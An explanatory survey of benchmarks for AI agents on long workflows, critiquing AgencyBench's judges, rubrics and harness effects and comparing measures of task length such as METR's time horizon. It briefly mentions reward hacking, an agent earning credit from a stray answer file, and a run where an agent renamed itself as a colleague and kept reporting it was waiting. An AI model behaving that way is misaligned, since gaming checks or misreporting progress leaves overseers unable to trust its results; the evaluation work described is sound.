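# Benchmarking AI agents on long real-world workflows

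## How agent benchmarks grew from single skills to whole workflows

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and software carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare agents. Before 2025 most of these benchmarks tested one skill at a time, on tasks that a person could finish in minutes. Since then designers have built tasks that resemble stretches of office or engineering work. These tasks involve several programs, can require up to hundreds of actions, and would sometimes take a person more than an hour. A score on them is a sound estimate of how much of that work an agent can do only if the designers have simulated the workplace, the people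 in it and the scoring well.

### An agent at work

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, take the audit of an expense claim as their example. The claimed amount is in a spreadsheet, the amount paid is on a photographed receipt, and the reimbursement rule is in a policy document. With invented amounts, a run might go like this:

1. The model receives the task and a list of tools, and requests the spreadsheet. The claim is for $84.
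2. It requests the photograph. The receipt shows $84, of which $12 is for wine.
3. It searches the policy document, which excludes alcohol.
4. It runs a short calculation, which returns $72.
5. It enters "approve $72" in the decision form and stops.

The *model* is the trained network that reads text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet by itself. The *harness* (called a "scaffold" in some papers) is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. A *tool call* is one request by the model to act, and a *turn* is one cycle in which the model acts and sees the result. A turn can include several calls, so the two counts can differ widely. In an audit of 32 receipts that both models completed correctly, Liu and colleagues recorded 50 calls in 9 turns for GPT-6.1 Terra and 85 calls in 58 turns for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

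Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. The *context* is the text available to the model at one time, and the model's context window limits its size. A whole run can use far more tokens than the context contains, because the harness typically resends the record of the run to the model at every turn. If that record grows evenly to 40,000 tokens over 50 turns, the model processes about a million tokens in total.

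The *deliverable* is the file, program or changed state that the agent must leave behind, in this case the entry in the form. A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment where the agent works or where its output is tested. A *simulated user* is a second language model that plays the person who gives the task, answers questions or comments on the work. A *rubric* is the list of criteria for a deliverable, usually each met or unmet. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) attaches a pass condition to every criterion. For example, if the criterion is that the agent checked for a backup before deleting files, the record must show a call to the backup service before any deletion. The *grader* applies the criteria, and may be a script, a language model or another agent that opens the files to check them.

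### From one skill to whole workflows

The benchmarks of 2023 are now dated, but later designers borrowed a good deal from them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. The model had to write a change to the code, and the grader applied the change and ran the project's tests. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the cases. A search program picked out files that matched the report, and the model wrote its change from those, so it was not an agent in the present sense.

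*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well agents could use websites. The researchers hosted their own copies of a shop, a forum, a code-sharing site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one task, the agent had to find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a project's description file. The grader checked the resulting page or database, so any path to the right result counted. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The researchers called the tasks "long-horizon", though they took people 110 seconds on average.

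The third skill was finding facts. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, such as what enrolment a government website lists for a particular acne trial. People answered 92% correctly, taking 6 to 17 minutes per question, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. BrowseComp extended this approach in 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short, easily verified answers, and that its makers checked that another person could not answer a question within ten minutes.

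Scores on these tests rose quickly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best combination of model and harness answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public validation questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter judge the older agent benchmarks "increasingly saturated", meaning that the best models' scores are now too high and too close together to separate them. GAIA also didn't test actions that change something in the world, such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, so an agent could get a perfect score without taking any. Mialon and colleagues had left these actions out because agents would have spammed live websites.

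The next group of benchmarks put agents in simulated worlds that they could change. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), GAIA was about retrieval, whereas in its successor, Gaia2, the agent changes the state of a simulated phone. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios over 12 apps and 101 tools, in an environment that changes while the agent works. One task is to message the day's colleagues about who should order a cab, and to order it if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored zero on the timed tasks because the simulated clock kept running while the model generated text. With that delay removed, it scored 34.4% on them. When the team first presented the benchmark, in *ARE* (2025), they already expected "rapid hill-climbing", meaning fast improvement in scores.

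Two other benchmarks from 2025 increased the number of tools and steps. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had agents experiment on small artificial worlds, for example by crossing alien organisms to work out their rules of inheritance. Runs at the heaviest setting averaged more than 400 tool calls, though these are not tasks that people are paid to do.

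Benchmarks published in 2026 combined length with recognisable work. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) strings up to five tasks together into scenarios such as building a board game feature by feature. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets computer workflows, such as an expense claim, that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of the short tasks but completes 20.6% of the long ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) moves from single workflows to a sequence of assignments within one job. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and the agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent works as a chip engineer, starting with a review of a processor upgrade and ending with notices to customers about faults in chips already sold.

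### How long the tasks are

The table sets the published figures side by side. A dash marks a figure that these sources do not supply.

| Benchmark | Tool calls or turns per task | Tokens per task | Human time per task | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (2023) | – | – | 110 seconds | own paper |
| GAIA (2023) | – | – | 6 to 17 minutes | own paper |
| τ-bench (2024) | 8 calls | 5,700 | – | rival: Luo and colleagues, *UltraHorizon* |
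| OSWorld, first version | about 30 steps | – | about 2 minutes | successor: *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Gaia2 (2025) | 22.5 turns | 10,000 | – | rivals: turns from Li and colleagues, *The Tool Decathlon*; tokens from Li and colleagues, *AgencyBench* |
| Toolathlon (2025) | 26.8 turns | 15,000 | – | turns from own paper; tokens from a rival, *AgencyBench* |
| UltraHorizon (2025) | over 60 calls; over 400 at the heaviest setting | over 35,000; over 200,000 | – | own paper |
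| AgencyBench (2026) | 90 calls per scenario | 1 million per scenario | – | own paper |
| OSWorld 2.0 (2026) | 318 calls | – | 1.6 hours | own paper |
| TAE-Bench (2026) | 15 to 106 calls, by model and type of task | 224,000 to 21.4 million | – | own paper |

τ-bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated user over several exchanges, is in the table as an example of the short tests that the newer papers set themselves against. TAE-Bench is the benchmark of *Beyond Task Success*.

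The rows are less comparable than they look. Figures from a rival's paper deserve some suspicion, since the rival has a reason to show that earlier tests were short and can also make mistakes. The comparison table in *AgencyBench* lists UltraHorizon at 200,000 tokens and 60 calls, but the token figure comes from UltraHorizon's heaviest setting and the call figure from its standard one. AgencyBench's own row gives figures per scenario. Its 32 scenarios contain 138 tasks, so 90 calls per scenario is about 21 calls per task, fewer than Toolathlon's 26.8 turns.

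The token column also mixes two measures. Luo and colleagues report the length of a run's record, while Liu and colleagues count everything the model processed, including text it reread at each turn. This largely explains how GPT-6 Astra could use 934,000 tokens for about 26 calls on TAE-Bench's harder tasks, when a standard UltraHorizon run has over 60 calls in about 35,000 tokens. Call counts depend on the agent as well as the task. On those same harder tasks, Gemini-4-Argon averaged 21 calls and MiniMax-M3 averaged 106. Human time is the only measure that doesn't depend on the agent, and most of the rows don't include it.

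### Why people became the bottleneck

Real work of this length involves other people. Someone has to answer the agent's questions, because people seldom say everything they mean. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter point out that a request to delete old documents to free up space tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. Someone also has to point out problems in drafts and, when the deliverable is a report or a game, judge its quality. A benchmark that used people for all this would need them again for every run of every model.

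Having people judge agents' work and answer their questions would take a lot of time. Liu and colleagues ran 27 models on 191 tasks, for a total of 5,157 runs. They used scripts to judge the runs, which would have taken a person about 860 hours at ten minutes each. *Continual Learning Exam* has 16,125 criteria and tested 17 combinations of model and harness, so one full pass could require up to 274,000 judgements. The actual number is lower because agents that fail a level don't reach later ones. Answering questions is more demanding in one respect, because the person must be available while the agent works. In *AgencyBench*, the average scenario took between 0.3 and 1.4 hours, depending on the model.

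In 2023, Mialon and colleagues warned that human evaluation would become less and less feasible as tasks grew more complex, and asked how anyone would evaluate a book written by an AI. They therefore used only questions with one short answer, which a script can compare with the correct one. Whole workflows can't be reduced to such questions, so designers of workflow benchmarks have replaced people with simulated users and automated graders. In *AgencyBench*, a simulated user tells the agent which criteria its work has failed, and scripts and model judges do the scoring. *OSWorld 2.0* has a simulated user that answers questions from a fixed stock of knowledge. Developers also want automated grading for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, because human judges could not keep up with the scoring. Froger and colleagues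 built their grader so that the same scenarios could serve for this training as well as for evaluation.

### From a score to an ability

These benchmarks are interesting because people use an agent's score to infer what share of such work it can do. Someone who reads that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* will probably conclude that it can do about a fifth of the computer work that takes a person an hour or two. This inference required fewer assumptions with GAIA, because each question had one right answer, the agent searched the real web, and no user took part. Workflow benchmarks are more realistic, but each simulated part adds an assumption. The inference now depends on at least eight assumptions, and most of them can fail in either direction, so a score may understate or overstate what an agent can do.

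1. **The tasks are long in the way that matters.** An audit of 32 receipts may be long because one easy step recurs 32 times, or because the last decision depends on something the agent read at the start. Real work has plenty of both, but they demand different abilities.
2. **The environment behaves like a workplace.** Its programs, records and interruptions must cause the difficulties that real ones cause, and few that real ones do not.
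3. **The simulated user behaves like a person.** If it is clearer, more patient or better informed than a real client, the agent gets help that it would not get at work.
4. **The criteria describe good work.** An expense decision can satisfy every item on a list and still be one that no accountant would sign.
5. **The grader applies the criteria correctly.** Sound criteria are of little use if a script rejects "$72.00" because it expected "72".
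6. **The agent did not earn its credit another way.** It might have found the expected answer in a stray file and never opened the receipt.
7. **The result belongs to the model and would recur.** The harness and the budget also shape a run, and so does luck. An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt at the same task.
8. **The tasks represent real jobs.** A fifth of a benchmark's workflows is a fifth of "such work" only if the designers' selection resembles what people in those occupations actually spend their time on.

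## AgencyBench, from task to score

AgencyBench combines a simulated user, sandboxes, rubrics, scripts and model judges. Li and colleagues, most of them in Shanghai, released it in January 2026 and published a final version at a computational linguistics conference in July. The paper includes the prompts for the judges and the simulated user, along with the full text of one scenario, so readers can follow a task from request to score and see what the score depends on.

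### The tasks

Twenty AI researchers, AI practitioners and software engineers collected the 138 tasks and arranged them in 32 scenarios. The tasks within a scenario get harder, and the agent builds on its earlier results. In ten scenarios, the agent has to make a game. Nine are coding problems, such as debugging a project or making it run faster, and five are research assignments. Three concern the visible part of a website (the front end) and three the server behind it (the back end). The other two test the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

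For each task, the experts wrote a query, a description of the deliverables, a rubric and the scripts that run the evaluation. Four other experts then reviewed the whole set, and a task went back for revision until all four approved it. The published scenario shows that the rubrics still included criteria an agent could not have known about.

### A board game in five tasks

In that scenario the agent programs Gomoku, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones until one wins by getting five in a row. The first query asks for a web page with a centred 15-by-15 board, a button labelled "Start Match" and a legend. The agent must deliver three files, which together provide a board 640 pixels square and a function that reports where things are on the page. It receives the query and the list of deliverables, but not the rubric.

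The agent works in an isolated workspace, with tools for editing files, running commands, searching the web and managing its context. When the agent finishes, the system copies its files to a Docker sandbox on another machine. A script there opens the page, clicks on it as a player would, and saves screenshots and recordings. To check that the game recognises a win, for example, the script plays nine moves that give black five in a row. The system then moves all this material to a separate folder for grading.

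If a task has an objectively checkable result, a script converts the share of checks that pass to a score from 0 to 10. Two model judges score games and front-end tasks instead. Claude Sonnet 4 scores the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the screenshots and recordings, and the task's score is the average of the two.

If the judge gives a score below 6, the simulated user responds to the agent. The simulated user is also Claude Sonnet 4, but with a different prompt. It receives the judge's score and comment, the rubric and the work itself, and writes a rejection that lists the unmet criteria, gives a reason for each, and tells the agent what to change. The agent then revises and resubmits its work.

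The paper shows these marks for one run of the Gomoku scenario:

| Task | What the query asks for | Text judge | Vision judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board, start button, legend | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | Alternating moves, status line, ring around the last stone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Detection of a win, undo, redo, replay | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | Saving, loading, resetting, scoreboard | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
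| 5 | Sidebar with statistics, playback of stored games | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The text judge rated the static board as off-centre and 600 pixels wide instead of 640, while the vision judge rated its size and centring as correct. Their average score of 5 falls below the threshold, although the vision judge's score alone would have passed the work. A script could have resolved the disagreement by measuring the board.

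The win-detection and saving tasks have the opposite problem. Both pass with 6.5, although a client would probably send the work back. Detecting a win is the first requirement in the win-detection query, but both judges reported errors in the function that does this, as well as an empty log file. In the saving task, both judges found that the program failed to restore a saved game properly.

The judges' instructions help explain these marks. Li and colleagues describe the score as the share of criteria met, so meeting 6 of 10 criteria gives 60%. But under the prompt, each judge gives a single whole number on a scale with verbal descriptions, where 6 or 7 means the core works but the output misses some edge cases or minor constraints. A mark of 7 is therefore closer to an overall grade than to a count of criteria, and a judge can report a serious fault and still award a pass.

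### The formulas

Li and colleagues compute five measures from these marks:

- **Average score** is the mean of the rubric scores, as a percentage.
- **Average attempts** = total attempts ÷ number of tasks. An agent that passes every task at once has an average of 1.
- **Pass@k** = tasks that reach 60% within k rounds ÷ number of tasks, for k = 1 and k = 2.
- **Attempt efficiency** = average score ÷ average attempts.
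- **Token efficiency** = average score ÷ millions of tokens consumed per scenario.

GPT-5.2 has an average score of 56.5 and needs 1.46 attempts per task, so its attempt efficiency is 56.5 / 1.46 = 38.7. This measure adds little information beyond the average score, because attempts per task range only from 1.46 to 1.79 across the models. Token efficiency is harder to interpret, since an agent can score well on it by stopping early. Qwen3-235B has less than half of GPT-5.2's average score but a higher token efficiency, 22.9 against 16.7.

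Pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. In AgencyBench, the agent revises its work after reading a list of its faults, so the name may mislead readers who know it from other benchmarks. The paper also doesn't specify whether the average score uses the first or last attempt at each task. This matters because a score after correction is weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone.

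### Results for models of late 2025

GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%, and Qwen3-235B the lowest, 27.0%. The five closed models, whose weights are not public, averaged 48.4%, compared with 32.1% for the four open models.

In the table below, the column for other scenarios averages the paper's scores for the five areas besides code, weighted by the number of scenarios in each. The pass columns show how many of the 32 scenarios were passed, calculated from the published percentages. Turns, tokens and hours are averages per scenario.

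| Model | Average score | Code scenarios | Other scenarios | Passed at first | Passed after feedback | Turns | Tokens (millions) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 50.7 | 58.9 | 9 | 17 | 89 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 | 56.1 | 5 | 9 | 36 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 23.5 | 55.1 | 9 | 12 | 37 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4 | 17.3 | 56.8 | 7 | 13 | 64 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
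| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.3 | 26.4 | 50.1 | 8 | 10 | 37 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | 38.6 | 11.9 | 48.0 | 9 | 12 | 105 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 34.2 | 11.8 | 38.0 | 2 | 8 | 65 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 28.6 | 11.6 | 34.0 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 27.0 | 4.6 | 34.8 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The average score appears to give every scenario equal weight. Weighting each of the six area scores by its number of scenarios reproduces the published averages to within a point for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, Kimi K2 Thinking, the same calculation gives about 30.6, but the paper reports 34.2.

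Each scenario has equal weight, so games and code, with 19 of the 32 scenarios, account for about 59% of the weight in the average. GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 8.8 points overall, and about 7.5 of those points come from the nine code scenarios. Without them, GPT-5.2 would lead by only about two points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be second. The order below first place also depends on the weighting. If each of the six areas counted equally, Grok 4.1 Fast would move from fifth place to third.

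For choosing a model for one kind of work, the scores for separate areas are more useful than the overall score, though some areas are very small. Gemini 3 Pro did best on games (60.7%) and on the three front-end scenarios (81.0%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 led in research (71.4%), and Grok 4.1 Fast led on the two MCP scenarios (68.6%).

Closed models outscore open ones even without the code tasks, averaging about 55% against about 39%. GLM-4.6 did much better than the other open models, though the group averages don't show it. It scored 59.2% on games, higher than every closed model except Gemini 3 Pro, and passed as many scenarios on the first attempt as GPT-5.2.

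These results cover models from late 2025, and the final version of the paper has the same nine models in its main results. A later study of how to train agents for long tasks, *daVinci-Agency* (2026), trained GLM-4.6 further on 239 examples built from chains of linked code changes in public software projects. This raised the model's score on AgencyBench's code scenarios from 11.9 to 15.9. The score is an average over nine scenarios, so raising just one of them from 0 to 100 would add about 11 points, more than twice this gain.

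### The same models in other harnesses

Li and colleagues ran the main experiment in their own harness. They then tested six models on ten scenarios in that harness and in two others, one made by Anthropic and one by OpenAI.

| Model | Li and colleagues' harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
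| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in the harness made by its developer, Anthropic. This is more than the gap between the closed and open groups in the main results, and it puts the model well above GPT-5.2's best score. Li and colleagues describe a "synergy" between closed models and their makers' software, but the evidence for a general pattern is weak. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's harness, while GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which Anthropic did not make, also did best in Anthropic's harness. Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of these two models may have trained them to work with it, but do not test this.

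The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Li and colleagues call the ten scenarios representative, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on them and 34.2 on the full set in the same harness. GLM-4.6 scored 33.6 on the ten and 38.6 on the full set, so it leads Kimi by about four points on the whole benchmark but trails by about 17 on the ten scenarios.

An appendix to the final version reports a second comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in the same three harnesses, which was not in the January version by Li and colleagues. Before the second round, the harnesses are almost level, with scores out of 10 of 6.13 in the researchers' own harness, 5.95 in Anthropic's and 6.18 in OpenAI's. After the second round, the scores are 6.59, 6.86 and 7.14. The advantage Anthropic's harness had in the first comparison almost disappears, and OpenAI's harness scores highest. The paper doesn't state which scenarios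 the appendix covers or explain why the two results differ. Harnesses can evidently change a score, but 20.5 points is a poor estimate of their usual effect.

### What a second attempt measures

Li and colleagues treat the improvement from Pass@1 to Pass@2 as a measure of how well a model corrects itself. They report a rise of 300% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

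The formula for Pass@k counts tasks, but the published rates seem to count scenarios. Each rate is a multiple of 1/32, rounded. GPT-5.2's 28.1% is 9 of 32 scenarios, and no whole number of tasks out of 138 gives that percentage. The attempt figures also fit this reading. If the maximum was two attempts, GPT-5.2's average of 1.46 would mean it needed only one attempt for 54% of its tasks, far above its 28.1% pass rate.

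On this reading, the 300% gain is an increase from 2 scenarios to 8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained six scenarios, from 7 to 13, and its percentage gain is smaller only because it started higher. GPT-5.2 gained the most, with eight. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained none, which Li and colleagues attribute to its "persistently adhering to erroneous paths despite external critique". They may be right, but a single scenario changes any of these rates by about three percentage points.

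The feedback also reveals the rubric, which is a larger problem. The rubric for the static Gomoku board requires the start button to be 96 pixels from the left and top edges of the window, give or take 6. It also requires 225 page elements with a particular class name, an internal label that players never see. The rubric for the diagnostics task requires a sidebar 260 pixels wide and 60 pixels from the right edge. None of these requirements is in the query or the list of deliverables. A skilled programmer would almost certainly miss some of them on the first attempt but could fix them within minutes of reading the simulated user's report.

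First-attempt scores therefore somewhat understate the agents' skill, because they partly test guesswork, while second-attempt scores overstate how well the agents would do without help. The difference between the two reflects both the ability to repair faulty work and the effect of learning what the grader wanted. Following a precise list of corrections is useful, and programmers do receive such lists from reviewers, but an ordinary client would more likely say that the button looks out of place and leave the programmer to work out where it should go. The prompt gives the simulated user the role of "Acceptance Testing Supervisor", which is a fair description.

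Two further experiments, neither of which Li and colleagues ran, could separate these effects. In one, the agent would receive the whole rubric at the start, so any later improvement would come from repair alone. In the other, the simulated user would describe faults only as a client might notice them.

Errors in one Gomoku task can also carry over to the next. From the second task on, the rubrics require earlier features to keep working and the layout to stay within the same tolerances. An agent can therefore lose marks five times for one misplaced button. The 138 tasks provide less independent evidence than 138 unrelated tasks would, and feedback on an early task can raise the scores on several later ones.

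### When one model grades and advises

Claude Sonnet 4 is both the text judge and the simulated user. The simulated user works from the judge's comment, so a mistake by the judge can become an instruction to the agent. If the text judge was wrong about the Gomoku board and the board really was 640 pixels wide, the simulated user would tell the agent to enlarge a correct board, and the same judge might then reward the change. The vision judge is a different model, which offers some protection on games and front-end tasks. On other tasks that need a model judge, the text judge decides alone.

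A judge may also favour work by models of its own family. The two Claude models tested rank second and fourth, which doesn't show whether there is such a bias. Gemini 3 Pro came first in games and front-end work, the two areas where a Gemini model supplies half of the mark. This could easily be a coincidence, since GLM-4.6 was only 1.5 points behind it on games. Regrading the same work with judges from other families could show whether the order holds.

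Li and colleagues compared both the feedback and the grading with human work. For the feedback, they drew 50 runs at random. Four experts wrote their own explanations of why the agent had failed the unmet criteria, and four others rated how well the simulated user's explanations agreed with these, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.69, which is good evidence that the simulated user explains a failed criterion much as an expert would. However, the experts used the same rubric, so the result cannot show whether a real client would know the criteria or mention them.

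Four experts scored 50 tasks using the rubrics, and their scores agreed with the model judges' at a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. This agreement suggests that the judges usually apply a rubric as experts do. It does not test whether a requirement such as the button's position belongs in the rubric, because the experts used the same criteria.

Li and colleagues report only a single figure for the 50 tasks. They do not give separate results for the text judge and the vision judge, or for work by different models, so the check cannot rule out favouritism towards some models. Nor do they report how often the four experts agreed with one another. The two judges' scores for the Gomoku board were six points apart, so at least one judge can be badly wrong on a task even when overall agreement is high.

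### The headline figures for length

According to the paper's summary, a scenario requires an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of execution. In the resource figures, however, the nine models averaged between 21 and 105 turns, and only GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 came near 90. The nine models used 1.2 to 4.1 million tokens per scenario on average. All of them averaged less than 1.5 hours, and four averaged 0.6 hours or less.

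A scenario took an average of about 53 turns, 2.2 million tokens and 0.8 hours across the nine models. The headline figures are therefore too high for turns and time and too low for tokens.

Another table in the paper lists how often each model used each tool. The totals range from 226 calls for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1,169 for GLM-4.6. With 32 scenarios, each model's total should be at least 32 times its number of turns per scenario, but for all nine models it is only 11 to 13 times that number. Either the tool counts cover about a third of the benchmark, or the turn figures are mislabeled.

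The counts show how much the length of a run depends on a model's habits. GPT-5.2 edited parts of existing files 146 times and wrote whole files 117 times, while GLM-4.6 made 15 partial edits and wrote whole files 381 times. Writing a whole file uses more tokens than making the same change with a partial edit. Running time is also a poor guide to the size of the job, since Qwen3-235B took 1.4 hours for 21 turns and GLM-4.6 took 0.6 hours for 105.

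## Human time, tool calls and tokens as measures of length

On AgencyBench, Qwen3-235B took the most hours per scenario, GLM-4.6 the most turns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most tokens, so which model had the longest runs depends on the measure. Whether agents can now handle "long" tasks, as some claim, also depends on how length is measured.

| Measure | What it counts | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
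| Human working time | Time a qualified person needs for the task | How well that person knows the project |
| Tool calls | Requests by the model to act | Retries; scripts that do many things in one call |
| Turns | Cycles of acting and seeing the result | How many calls the model puts in one turn |
| Tokens consumed | All text the model processes during the run | Rereading of earlier text |
| Context held | Text available to the model at one moment | Whether the harness shortens the record |
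| Clock time | Time from start to finish | Server speed; waiting |
| Dependent steps | Longest chain in which each step needs an earlier result | How the agent plans the work |

Dependent steps are the hardest of these to count, because someone has to decide which earlier results each step needed. An agent that audits 32 receipts with three calls each makes 96 calls, but no receipt depends on another, so the longest chain has only about three steps and a mistake on the first receipt spoils only one decision. An agent repairing a program in which every fix exposes the next fault may need only 30 calls, but they form a single chain, so a mistake in the first repair can spoil everything after it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore reject any single step count as a definition. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track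 of earlier results, respecting the dependencies between steps, or recovering from errors.

### The length of a task and the length of a run

A task requires a certain number of operations, but a run may contain many more. Wang and colleagues call the first number the required horizon and the second the realised horizon. They note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, as would happen, for instance, if each operation worked one time in four and the agent repeated it until it did.

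A long run can accomplish very little. In one run in a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but the only changes the agent made to its environment were the new account name and the message. A competent run would probably have been much shorter.

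Weak agents can also produce short runs by giving up. Average call counts therefore reflect both what the task requires and the agents' habits and errors. On TAE-Bench's harder tasks, two models averaged 21 and 106 calls, but neither average is the number of calls the tasks require. The shortest successful run is a better guide because, at least with the same tools, the task cannot require more calls than that run used.

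### What "a million tokens" can mean

Suppose that an agent makes 90 calls, one per turn, and that each call and its result add 244 tokens to the record. If the harness sends the whole record to the model each time, the model processes 244 tokens in the first turn, 488 in the second and 21,960 in the last. The total is

244 × (1 + 2 + … + 90) = 244 × 4,095 = 999,180 tokens.

The run uses about a million tokens, but its context never exceeds about 22,000. If each of *n* calls adds *a* tokens, the final context is *a* × *n* tokens and the total is *a* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2. Doubling the number of calls doubles the context but roughly quadruples the total. Fixed instructions also add to the total at every call. A 5,000-token prompt would add 450,000 tokens to the total over the 90 calls, but only 5,000 to the context.

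A "million-token task" can mean that the model has a million tokens available at once, that a million tokens of new material pass through the run, or that the total reaches a million mainly through rereading. The first tests whether a model can find and use information in a very large text. The last may involve no more text than a long magazine article. AgencyBench's nine models averaged about 2.2 million tokens over 53 turns. If that total includes rereading and the context grew evenly, the context reached only about 81,000 tokens by the end.

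### Long easy runs and short hard ones

Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, is a useful test of these measures. According to Wang and colleagues, its runs exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. In an invented programming task, by comparison, an expert needs four hours to find out why a program occasionally produces a wrong total when two people save at the same moment. The repair is one line, and a strong agent might finish the task in 15 calls and 60,000 tokens.

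The vending run is more than 300 times as long as the repair in tokens, but that doesn't show that an agent able to run the business could also find the fault. The repair requires a difficult piece of reasoning, while the business requires the agent to remember what it ordered and when the delivery is due. Every model in the Vending-Bench experiments had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. An agent has few chances to make these record-keeping errors in a four-hour repair.

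Even the 20 million tokens do not necessarily require a huge context. If each call added 244 tokens and the agent reread the full context every time, it would reach that total in about 405 calls, with a final context of just under 100,000 tokens. Token totals are a poor measure of difficulty, though they are useful for estimating cost.

Human working time tracks difficulty more closely, provided the work is a single task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has made human time the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rules out adding up the times for separate problems, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

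### METR's 50% time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and estimates it as follows:

1. **Collect tasks.** The set released in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from single steps of a few seconds to about 30 hours of work, and a program scores each one automatically.
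2. **Time people.** Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need 30 and 120 minutes, this is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.
3. **Run the agent.** It attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means earning credit without doing what the task asks.
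4. **Fit a curve.** METR assumes that the chance of success, *p*, falls with human time, *t*, according to a logistic formula: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. Stronger agents have a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the human time doubles.
5. **Find the crossing.** At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α / β, and the horizon is 2 to the power α / β.

With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.7, and *t* in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same curve gives the chance of success at other lengths:

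| Human time | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min | 1,024 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

A user who needs the agent to succeed four times in five can therefore rely on it only for tasks of about 16 minutes, a quarter of the headline figure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports a real gap just as large in METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, which were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

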